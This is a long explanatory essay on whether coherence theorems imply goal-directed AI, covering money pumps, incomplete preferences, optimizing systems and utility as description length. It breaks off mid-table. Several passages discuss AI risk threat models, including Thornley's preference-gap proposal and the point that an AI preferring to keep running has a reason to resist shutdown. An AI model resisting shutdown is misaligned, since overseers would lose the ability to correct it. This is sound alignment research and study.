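In 2019, Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever it actually causes and 0 to everything else. But he thinks the important question is whether it is a good idea to model the object that way. On his account, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser.

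Fernandez compares two programs for predicting the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the one that scores highest under the constructed utility function. The second program is longer but predicts no better, and he likens its theory of the robot to the explanation "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

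This is close to Yudkowsky's demand that stating a goal should shorten the description of what happens, except that Fernandez uses it to define goal-directedness. A program's length depends on the programming language, but he points out that switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for a system with a long and varied record, but it matters more for the twitching robot, whose whole description may be shorter than the fixed amount.

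The co-author who had corrected Shah's scoring hoped that considering complexity would preserve much of the original argument too. Most policies are far too complicated for anyone to build. If a robot sees a red or green lamp 300 times, there are about 10^90 possible sequences of colours, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. No machine could store a separate entry for each sequence, so a real one has to follow a much shorter rule. Shah agreed with the general point, but noted that one could still build a robot that twitches at random, so a short rule doesn't have to involve a goal.

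Shah also thought Fernandez's definition couldn't support an argument about danger, because the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people without technical expertise, including some of his relatives, have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal. He asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world.

Shah had drawn the underlying distinction in an earlier essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. If our best model of a system is that it pursues a goal, this may be only because we know very little about the system, or it may be because the model predicts accurately, even in new situations. Shah uses OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, to show how knowledge of a system can replace a model of its goal. Once we know that it learned by playing against itself, we can predict that it has never met certain tricks,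 such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. We couldn't have predicted this just from knowing that it plays to win.

One reply to the laptop objection was that a system is more dangerous the more optimisation power our best model ascribes to it. Fernandez's definition is supposed to cover mice too, and nobody expects mice to take over. Someone who suspects her laptop of wanting to ruin her afternoon doesn't think it has much power over anything else. This reply seems to deal with the laptop, but it doesn't remove the problem of ignorance, because people who explained storms as the work of gods ascribed enormous power to those gods.

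Another commenter liked the definition but saw a practical difficulty. To find out whether a proposed AI fits the model, we would have to calculate how it behaves and compare this with how various maximisers would behave. But if we could do that, we could check directly whether the AI would deceive us. This is a serious problem for machines that nobody has built, but for an existing system, we can fit a utility function to part of its recorded behaviour and test how well the function predicts the rest. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this kind of fit into a formal measure.

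### What the robot would have done

A critical reviewer of Shah's essay suggested another way to give expected utility content, which is to specify everything a system would do in circumstances that didn't arise. The reviewer said that this is often possible in practice and that it weakens Shah's argument. Shah agreed that with this counterfactual behaviour, "EU maximization is not vacuous", and said he might retitle the essay to claim only that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. But he didn't see how anyone could learn a machine's counterfactual behaviour just from being told that it is intelligent.

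Shah seems to have conceded more than he needed to. His construction assumes we know what the agent would do after every possible history, so it already includes counterfactual behaviour. In the lamp example, the robot sees only one colour, but its policy covers both, and so do our scores. If the lamp shows red, learning what the robot would have done on green can't refute a utility function we built from that information.

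With all-or-nothing scores, if the robot somehow stays still at the first step, every history that could follow scores 0, so the utility function no longer favours any particular second action. Shah's version gives a point for each matching action, which avoids this problem as long as the number of steps is fixed.

Counterfactual choices can rule out a utility function if we settle in advance what counts as an outcome. Suppose a robot puts a box on the left when the alternative is the middle, in the middle when the alternative is the right, and on the right when the alternative is the left. No utility function over the three positions can favour all of these choices. But if outcomes are histories, "on the left when it could have been in the middle" and "on the left when it could have been on the right" are different outcomes, and a utility function can favour all three choices. Philosophers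 call distinguishing outcomes in this way fine individuation. Shah's concession is therefore right only if we also restrict what counts as an outcome.

Counterfactual behaviour is still good evidence about which simple goal a system has, if it has one. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move under the rules, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. If someone reverses the rules so that getting three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. Each program maximises some utility function over histories, but "it plays to win" correctly predicts only the first program's behaviour under the new rules.

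## The exploitable trader: does competence produce consistent goals?

A trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. Someone offers it a cherry in exchange for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The trader accepts all three swaps and ends up with an apple again and three cents less. Since its preferences haven't changed, the next round will cost it another three cents.

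These preferences break the transitivity axiom, so no utility function over fruit fits them, and the trader loses money because of it.

The twitching robot showed that we can't infer goals from the existence of a utility function. The money pump may provide another argument for the steering model. If inconsistent preferences make an agent lose money, and capable machines don't keep losing money for nothing, perhaps we can infer consistent preferences from competence alone.

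### From lost pennies to a forecast

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems will want to be rational, and will therefore express their goals as a utility function and protect it from change. Shah noted in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that Omohundro counts something as an AI only if it has goals it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. So Omohundro explains how a system with goals might come to pursue them consistently, but not where the goals come from.

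Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) uses the same idea to get numbers as well as rankings. In one of its examples, a hospital with a limited budget spends $900,000 on a treatment that saves one life, and turns down nine others that would each save a life for $100,000. By moving the money, it could save nine people instead of one. If no such improvement is left, there is some price below which the hospital buys every treatment that saves a life, and above which it buys none. We can read that price as the value the hospital places on a life, even if nobody there has ever written it down.

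Yudkowsky claims that if an agent's trade-offs never leave it with less of what it wants than it could have had, we can view it as having a consistent utility function. He doesn't claim to prove what anyone must want, and he allows that someone might prefer certain apples to others.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, identifies three premises in the forecast that people draw from such examples. The first is that there is a money pump for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so an agent that violates any of them is exploitable. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. The third is that knowing an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

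Bales rejects all three premises. He argues against the last much as Shah does, saying that the forecast is empty unless we limit which utility functions we may attribute to a machine. The other two raise new problems.

### Agents that can't rank everything

Philosophers have built money pumps against agents that violate transitivity, independence or completeness, but Bales reports that nobody has built one against agents that violate continuity. An agent can violate continuity by refusing to risk some disaster at any odds. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of the disaster, a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so this strange behaviour doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales also thinks a sensible machine might behave this way. If it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, it would pay a fixed price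 for any reduction in the risk.

This is a small gap for the steering model. An agent that puts avoiding one disaster above everything else still steers the world away from that disaster, and Bales notes that formal models of agents can do without continuity.

Completeness matters more. The forecast needs a theorem showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must follow a strategy that is worse than another one available to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes completeness, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences loses anything.

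Suppose an agent has a job offer in Lisbon at €40,000 a year (A), which it prefers to the same job at €39,000 (A−). It could also take a job in Oslo (B), which is so different that the agent can't rank it against either Lisbon offer. This differs from indifference, because an agent that thought Oslo exactly as good as Lisbon at €40,000 would prefer Oslo to Lisbon at €39,000.

The agent starts with A and has no objection to swapping it for B, or to then swapping B for A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up €1,000 a year worse off. But unlike the fruit trader, it doesn't positively want either swap, so it is free to refuse them.

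Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up A for B, it refuses A− and goes to Oslo. If the agent's preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, this rule never makes it refuse something it prefers to what it has. If it preferred A− to Oslo, it would also prefer A to Oslo, and so wouldn't have given A up.

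For the fruit trader, the rule stops the pump after one penny, but only by making the trader refuse a fruit it prefers to the one it holds. It would pay the penny to swap its apple for a cherry and then refuse to swap the cherry for a banana, because it prefers apples to bananas and has already turned down an apple.

The choices of Thornley's agent depend on its past. If it had started with the Oslo job and never heard about A, it might well have taken A−. So no utility function over the jobs alone predicts its choices, but the agent never ends up worse off by its own standards.

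Thornley also proposes training agents to have a gap in their preferences, so that they prefer neither shutting down early nor running for longer. An AI that prefers to run for longer has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers to shut down early has a reason to seek it. Exact indifference doesn't help much, because any small change in the value of either outcome would create a preference. A preference gap can survive small changes.

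A critic commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to agents with a certain kind of coherence. The critic also found completeness quite reasonable. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but he discusses this only in a footnote. He defines preferences by what an agent would choose, which may make it harder to distinguish being indifferent between two options from being unable to rank them.

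One can also fit a utility function to Thornley's agent by counting "Lisbon at €39,000 after turning down €40,000" as a separate outcome. One of Thornley's defenders replied that this removes nearly all the predictive content from the original argument. That argument relied on the AI noticing that its preferences caused it losses and correcting them, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule won't notice any such losses.

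Thornley seems to be right that competence doesn't strictly require complete preferences, but his example doesn't settle whether training tends to produce them anyway.

### What counts as waste

The money pump also depends on the pennies. Without them, the trader ends up where it began, having lost nothing. John Wentworth pointed this out in a review of Yudkowsky's essay. He argues that coherence theorems assume some resource, such as money, that the system generally wants more of because it is useful for getting other things. The system then prefers X to Y if it will spend some of the resource to get from Y to X. It is inconsistent if it reaches a result that it could certainly have reached by spending less of it.

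This lets consistency rule out some behaviour, but we need a reason to think the system wants the resource. A reviewer of Shah's essay thought that refusing to hand over limitless dollars for nothing implies some degree of goal-direction. Shah replied that handing them over violates no theorem. The giver might think the recipient would use the money better, or might value the recipient's happiness.

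Wentworth also warns that a change of mind isn't always a sign of waste. A bookmaker with private information will sometimes change the odds for no reason others can see, and may lose no money by doing so. The theorems don't handle such cases well, and he thinks the arguments about how an agent should revise its beliefs over time are much weaker than those about its choices at a single moment.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell proved that consistency can rule out some policies. They assume that each action has a definite result and that utility depends only on the final state of the world. Under these assumptions, some policies can't be optimal for any utility function except the trivial one that gives every final state the same score.

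For example, suppose an agent takes its last action in one of three rooms. It would take the apple in a room offering an apple or a banana, the banana in a room offering a banana or a cherry, and the cherry in a room offering a cherry or an apple. This policy is optimal only if the apple scores at least as high as the banana, the banana at least as high as the cherry, and the cherry at least as high as the apple, which means all three scores must be equal.

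The argument rules out two of the eight possible policies for these rooms, this one and its reverse. With more outcomes, it rules out a much larger share. With ten final states and a choice between every pair, there are about 35 trillion policies, and only about one in ten million fits a ranking without ties.

So if we know that a machine cares only about the final state, we can infer a lot about its choices from their consistency. But the toy theorem assumes that the machine cares only about the final state, so the proof gives us no reason to believe that it does.

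### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

Even if every inconsistency exposed an agent to some money pump, we would still need a reason to think that advanced AI will avoid them all. The usual reason is that exploitable preferences make a system less capable, and developers will work hard to make their systems capable, keep the ones that do best, and use AI to improve them further. Bales finds this argument somewhat persuasive, but he doubts these pressures would remove every inconsistency.

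He points out that companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have transitive preferences while the board's majority preferences are cyclic, like the fruit trader's. Presumably this does companies little harm, or voting has other benefits that outweigh the harm.

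More intelligence might even make consistency harder. Bales cites earlier work reporting that many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans violate. This may be because a mind that notices more can have more fine-grained preferences, and so has more opportunities to contradict itself.

An agent also loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody operates it, and that person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Someone who wants to exploit an AI can usually do so in other ways, such as lying to it or threatening it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those.

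Making a system's goals consistent takes effort that developers could instead put into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Maximising expected utility exactly over a detailed description of the world also takes an impossible amount of computation, although a machine may be able to approximate it or use a coarser description.

An inconsistent AI might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

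Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. But he accepts that exploitation may push AI toward approximating an expected-utility maximiser, particularly in situations it often faces where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems about right. The fruit trader could lose its savings to anyone with three pieces of fruit, so we should expect training or competition to fix its preferences quickly. But an inconsistency that would cost a machine a few cents once could last indefinitely.

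He recommends using expected utility theory alongside game theory and less formal ideas about goals, and calls such models "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". He also suggests that whether an AI has goals, and which ones, may matter more than whether it fits the mathematics.

### A pressure toward goals

Grace had already argued in 2021 that consistency could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. She accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but this only means that consistency never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero.

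She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits it. Coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the system actually has. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go up a mountain or down to the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but we should expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

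Her more realistic example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and still can't go to the morning classes. The program's goal may simply be to agree to offers, in which case it has done well. But if its goal is for the user to have both a good membership and money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

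Grace describes three sources of pressure toward consistency. An agent may revise its own preferences, its makers may revise them, or more consistent agents may outcompete it. The makers have a reason to revise the agent's preferences even if they are already consistent with each other. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays, together you have wasted money.

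Greater consistency might still lead to more twitching rather than more steering. Grace guesses that it usually won't, because a repaired agent tends to resemble the original. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of balls, or about something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It will then stop undoing its own work, much as a car gets further with one driver than with two who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other.

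She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long. A commenter added that an agent may find an easy way to block one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure without making its preferences consistent.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real machine to have the inner preferences she describes. When she tries to define one, she describes a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a computer game. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health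 points as possible would make no progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, answered that a number for deciding which patients to treat first would be a great advance for doctors, even if nobody could define "damage" precisely. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for that purpose. Using the steering forecast is more like deciding whom to treat than like designing a liver, so the objection seems stronger against using utility functions to reason about how an AI should work internally.

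Shah thought Grace had misunderstood what he was objecting to, which was the inference that a machine must care about something because it is intelligent. He doubted, for example, that an extremely capable expert system would care about anything, and he thought it questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, did. He did not dispute that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things is better off pursuing them consistently.

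Grace then restated her view as the claim that machines with weak goals have a reason to reform until their goals are strong. Shah said this argument made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. They agreed that the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goals at all. Grace's later summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, likewise describes a "non-zero pressure" toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, only in systems that have some minimal goal-directedness to begin with.

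### Training that grades outcomes

In 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a comment under Shah's essay, using the example of apples, bananas and cherries. He thought the objection about histories completely missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they have ranked desires. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he said training would eliminate that preference.

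A critic in the same thread replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that such an agent, if highly competent, will pursue them in the dangerous ways people worry about. The critic accepted that training can make an agent care about outcomes, especially the increasingly common kind that rewards a model when its final result passes an automatic check. But this is a prediction about what developers will do, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences. The critic thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume it without argument.

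Like the other side, the critic very strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. The two sides disagree more about what supports this forecast. Nobody has proved that powerful AI must be this way, so the critic thinks there may be room to design an AI that also cares about other things, such as how it gets its results. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* likewise lists preferences about outcomes among three apparent reasons he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about making AI safe.

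Graded training seems a better reason to expect steering than the money pump, because it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the machine. But training will discourage going round in a circle only if doing so uses up time or money that counts towards the grade. A developer can also grade the steps a system takes, not just the result. And a system can earn high grades through habits that work only in situations like those it trained on, as with the program that looked up its noughts-and-crosses moves in a table.

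The critic illustrated the missing premise with a classroom of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they finish with, and only want the share prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 and 666. Anyone who did want fake money could easily make a profit. Another commenter replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. The critic answered that a market does favour traders who want money, but that the dispute is about whether an AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes.

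A similar contest might take place inside a single AI. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, the goal-directed part will tend to eliminate the rest. Shah thought this seemed right, but he was wary of talking about "parts" of an AI and said that proving it would require some assumption about the rest of the system.

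## The ball, the tree and the building crew: steering as a physical pattern

The examples of the twitching robot and the fruit trader both concern whether steering follows from an agent's preferences. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint instead defines steering as a pattern in how a physical system changes over time. His definition doesn't mention preferences, beliefs or agents.

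Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep moving toward the target set when something disturbs it on the way. He applies the definition to the whole system, both whatever does the work and whatever it works on.

His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the lowest point on the curve y = (x² − 2)² by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving downhill, further where the slope is steeper. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then about 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. If someone then pauses the program and changes the guess to 2, the next move takes it to 1.2, and later moves bring it back to 1.41. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

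The basin has limits, though. Overwriting the guess with −1 would send the program to minus the square root of two, the curve's other lowest point, although Flint says the program can start from any number.

### From a rolling ball to a building site

Flint's other examples range from very simple systems to groups of people.

| System | Target set | It recovers if someone... | It fails if someone... |
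|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | pushes the ball back up the slope | turns the ball into a cube |
| The same ball, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Ball at the bottom | puts a barrier across the slope | cuts the robot's wires |
| Tree in fertile soil | Fully grown tree | cuts off a branch | burns the tree to ash |
| Building crew with materials and a plan | House that matches the plan | removes some walls overnight | destroys the materials |

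The first two systems have the same target set but differ in what they can overcome. A barrier stops a ball rolling on its own, but a capable robot will lift the ball over it. Flint imagines a series of systems between these two, each able to cope with more disturbances than the last, and concludes that optimization is a matter of degree. The robot also adds weak points. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, but hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

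A target set can contain many different states. Cutting a branch off a young tree will probably change its final shape, but the tree still grows to full size, and many arrangements of branches and leaves count as fully grown. Those arrangements are still a tiny fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms, and most of those ways produce a uniform gas.

Flint also gives two examples of systems that don't qualify. If you move one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they will probably all stop in different places. If you nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit rather than returning to the old one.

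A reader of the essay replied that both verdicts depend on which target we ask about. Thin air gradually slows a satellite in low orbit until it ends up as scorched wreckage on the ground, and a small nudge won't prevent this. The satellite is therefore an optimizing system if the target is wreckage, but not if the target is a particular orbit.

### A tiny change that moves the target

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways, one of which is robustness: how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but perhaps not if someone alters critical code in its memory.

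Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that steers from the part being steered. We can easily separate a robot from the vase it carries across a room, but a tree is harder to divide. We can't easily single out the tree's DNA as the part that steers, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and the cell depends on the rest of the tree for water and energy. Natural selection explains why such trees exist, but it doesn't steer this particular tree.

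A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target without making it worse at reaching targets. To make the ball roll somewhere else, someone would have to reshape the valley. But reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, and it would still get past barriers just as well. The tree is in between, because giving it differently shaped leaves would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

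Of the three properties, retargetability is the closest to what we mean by having a goal. Expected utility theory describes an agent's utility function separately from its probabilities, so we can imagine replacing the utilities without changing what the agent knows. A retargetable system has a physical counterpart to this separation. The two programs that play noughts and crosses differ in this respect, because reversing the rules gives a new goal only to the one that searches.

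Knowing where the robot is programmed to take the ball therefore helps us predict what will happen, just as knowing where a driver is heading does. Without the robot, the shape of the valley is enough to predict where the ball will end up.

But retargetability doesn't require much intelligence. Turning the dial on a thermostat gives a heating system a new target, and so does tampering with the sensor so that it reads too low. One of Flint's readers noticed that such changes retarget the system only if they affect a step before the decision to switch the heating on. Damaging the radiators would make the system worse at reaching its target but wouldn't change the target.

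### The bottle cap

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had already argued in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that definitions of this kind should not count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. But it would count if we define a system as optimising a quantity when that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, because without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill.

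Filan accepts that Yudkowsky's definition avoids this result, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions optimisation. His harder example is his liver, which is too complicated to describe so simply. If it stopped working, he couldn't earn money, and his bank balance would be much lower. Yet it seems wrong to call his liver an optimiser of his bank balance.

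Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because a water molecule that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. The system made up of the economy and a person who wants money tends toward states in which that person has more of it. Flint thinks there is no answer to whether the person's liver does the optimising, just as there is none to whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

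The requirement that excludes the cap also excludes some things we would want to include. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position, and stops caring once anyone disturbs the pieces. Its target set and basin are the same, as with the cap, even if it can fend off every intruder. We could fix this by counting the intruders as part of the system, which then moves from a state with a thief at the door to one with no thief and the chess set untouched. But then whether the AI qualifies depends on what we chose to count as part of the system.

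A commenter on Filan's essay suggested a better way to tell the two apart, by comparing an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms. Both stay on the bottle in ordinary conditions, but the superintelligent cap would also stay on if people tried hard to remove it. This is close to what Flint means by robustness, and it doesn't require the target set to be smaller than the basin.

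Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could check a program for optimisation before running it. He wrote in a later review of his essay that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

He also found the opposite kind of counterexample. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes optimisers that don't raise the quantity they are optimising above what it would be without them. Suppose one robot is pushing a ball downhill while another waits to take over if the first one fails. The first robot is steering the ball, although removing it would make no difference to where the ball ends up. Flint's definition counts the ball and both robots as an optimizing system, but it doesn't identify which robot is steering.

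### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but there is no natural way to measure the size of either. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that counting states doesn't work when there are infinitely many. For example, we can pair the positive numbers one-to-one with the numbers between 1.41 and 1.42, so a program that starts from any positive number and always finishes between 1.41 and 1.42 would count as having a target set as large as its basin. Measuring length instead gives a more sensible answer here, but then someone has to choose the scale.

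Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, showed that the choice of state description matters even when the number of states is finite. Suppose a system has 8 possible states and always moves to the same one. If we measure how narrow the target is in bits, as Yudkowsky does, the result is log₂(8 ÷ 1) = 3 bits. Suppose we then add ten dummy yes/no variables to the description and a rule that always resets them to zero. Each variable doubles the number of states, giving 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192. The target is still a single state, so the result is now log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits, even though the system is no better at anything that matters.

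Gleave's more realistic example is a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. Storing the variable in more memory makes this look like a greater achievement. Gleave suggested using the simplest description of the possible states, but suspected that observers would still disagree about which description was simplest.

Whether the whole universe counts as an optimising system depends on the same choice. The universe tends toward disorder, but almost all exact arrangements of its particles are already disordered, so Flint says the target set is nearly as large as the basin. A commenter replied that if we instead count the states we can tell apart on a large scale, there may be only one fully disordered state, which would make the universe an extremely powerful optimiser.

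Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), explains why some choice of this kind is unavoidable. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never become the same state. A closed system therefore can't funnel many exact states into a few, but part of it can if the rest ends up in correspondingly more states.

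Daniel C lists three ways an agent can do this. It can release heat into the surroundings, store a record of the original disorder in its memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is arranging. A building crew in a sealed chamber can turn scattered timber into a house, but their work warms the air. Many starting states lead to a few final ones if we describe only the building, but not if we describe every molecule in the chamber.

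### The metal bar, the speeding traveller and the one-step solver

If you heat one end of a metal bar, its temperature eventually evens out. The same happens from almost any starting pattern of temperatures, and again if you reheat one end. A commenter on Flint's essay therefore asked whether the bar is an optimizing system. The bar is in one way more robust than an AI, because removing a small piece of it doesn't stop heat from spreading, while deleting a small piece of an AI's computer might disable the AI completely.

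In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail accepts this consequence and treats such systems as boring optimisers, with agents being more interesting. Vanessa Kosoy was less satisfied, and pointed out in a review of Flint's essay that mathematicians who study changing systems already call Flint's target set an "attractor". Kosoy also considered the part about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will by definition head for the target.

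Kosoy mainly objected that Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. If the definition ignores this, the risks from optimization include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from the risks of AI. This seems right, and it limits what we can predict from Flint's pattern. Seeing a robot bring a ball to the bottom of one valley a hundred times gives us little reason to expect it to succeed in a valley of a different shape, unless we also know that it can learn.

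Richard Ngo raised the case of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. She will try to exceed any speed she reaches, so no set of states can serve as her target. Flint acknowledges that his example of a person earning money has the same difficulty, since a bank balance has no upper limit. Ngo suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and asking whether the system increases its value despite disturbances. This handles the traveller well and makes the definition much more like expected utility theory, but it brings back the problem of utility functions chosen after the fact.

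John Wentworth objected that some optimisers don't move toward their answer gradually. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2x − 6, set this to zero and get x = 3. It makes no series of guesses that someone could disturb. One reply was that the memory reserved for the answer could start with any number and always ends up holding 3. But by that standard, a program that just prints 3 is also an optimizing system, and Wentworth thought the first program was an optimiser in a much stronger sense.

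A better test might be to disturb the problem instead of the answer. If we change the 3 in the formula to a 5, the solver's answer changes to 5, but the other program still prints 3.

### A bridge to expected utility

In 2022, Abram Demski and three colleagues tried to connect Flint's definition to expected utility theory. They began with the problem that the twitching robot illustrates, using the example of a rock that supposedly most prefers to sit still, or to roll if something bumps it. Flint's definition doesn't count a rock sitting still as an optimizing system. So if they could show that expected-utility maximisers tend to be robust optimizing systems, we could predict more from knowing that something is a maximiser.

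To connect the two, they needed to put probabilities and utilities on the same objects, and they chose trajectories, which are complete paths through the possible states. To say how likely a state is, we have to specify a time. The state's probability is then the total probability of all the trajectories that pass through it at that time. For example, if a ball can be in the left or right half of a valley at each of three times, there are eight trajectories. Four of them have the ball on the left at the second time, and adding their probabilities gives the chance of finding it there.

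They also gave utilities to trajectories. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, they defined the utility of a group of trajectories as the probability-weighted average of its members' utilities. If a group contains two trajectories, one with probability 0.3 and utility 10 and the other with probability 0.1 and utility 2, its utility is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 8. An agent then maximises expected utility by choosing the group with the highest average from those it can bring about.

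They argue that this whole structure belongs to an observer's model of the world, not the world itself. Only one trajectory happens, and the others are possible only in the sense that the observer can't rule them out. Whether a target is small also depends on how unlikely the observer thinks it is. This gives them an answer to Gleave, because an observer has no reason to include ten dummy variables in the model.

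But once an observer knows that a powerful optimiser is at work, the target becomes likely, so it is no longer small. A commenter suggested measuring how likely the target would be if there were no agent, or if the agent acted at random. The reply was that this can be hard to specify. Demski found the same difficulty with the driver who turns at random.

Daniel C's work on thermodynamics relies less on observers by measuring a state's disorder as the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. That length depends only slightly on the choice of computer. On this view, how much a system can still rearrange its surroundings is a fact about its physical state, whatever anyone believes about it. But someone must still decide how coarsely to describe the state.

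The 2022 attempt stopped before proving its main claim. The expected theorem was roughly that a system becomes a more robust optimizing system as the agent it contains has more actions to choose from. Proving this would first require defining an action. An agent might choose among groups of future trajectories, change the rules by which the system moves, or be part of the system from the start, with its design helping to determine what happens. The attempt also left open whether expected-utility maximisers reach their targets by shorter paths.

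Any such theorem will need restrictions on the utility function. The paper defines utility over whole trajectories, so the rock can still have a utility function that favours exactly what it does. Attitudes to risk are also a problem. Suppose an agent can either get an outcome with utility 3 for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of an outcome with utility 100, and otherwise get nothing. An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 10. Nine times out of ten it gets nothing, so it doesn't reliably reach any outcome it likes.

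### Making the world easy to describe

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) instead builds on the idea that an efficient code uses short labels for common things and long labels for rare ones. Morse code, for instance, uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. Wentworth designs a code in which the outcomes an agent likes have short labels, so maximising expected utility means minimising the average length of a description.

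The derivation has four steps:

1. The best code for a given set of probabilities uses −log₂ q(x) bits for an outcome x with probability q(x).
2. For any utility function u, let q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. The label for x then has a length of log₂ Z − u(x) bits.
4. Averaging over an action's possible outcomes gives an expected length of log₂ Z − expected utility. Since log₂ Z is the same for every action, the action with the shortest expected label has the highest expected utility.

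The q's describe an imaginary world in which the outcomes the agent likes are common, so they are not forecasts. Here is how the code might work for a building site.

| Outcome | Utility | 2^u | Probability in the model | Label length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Half-built house | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
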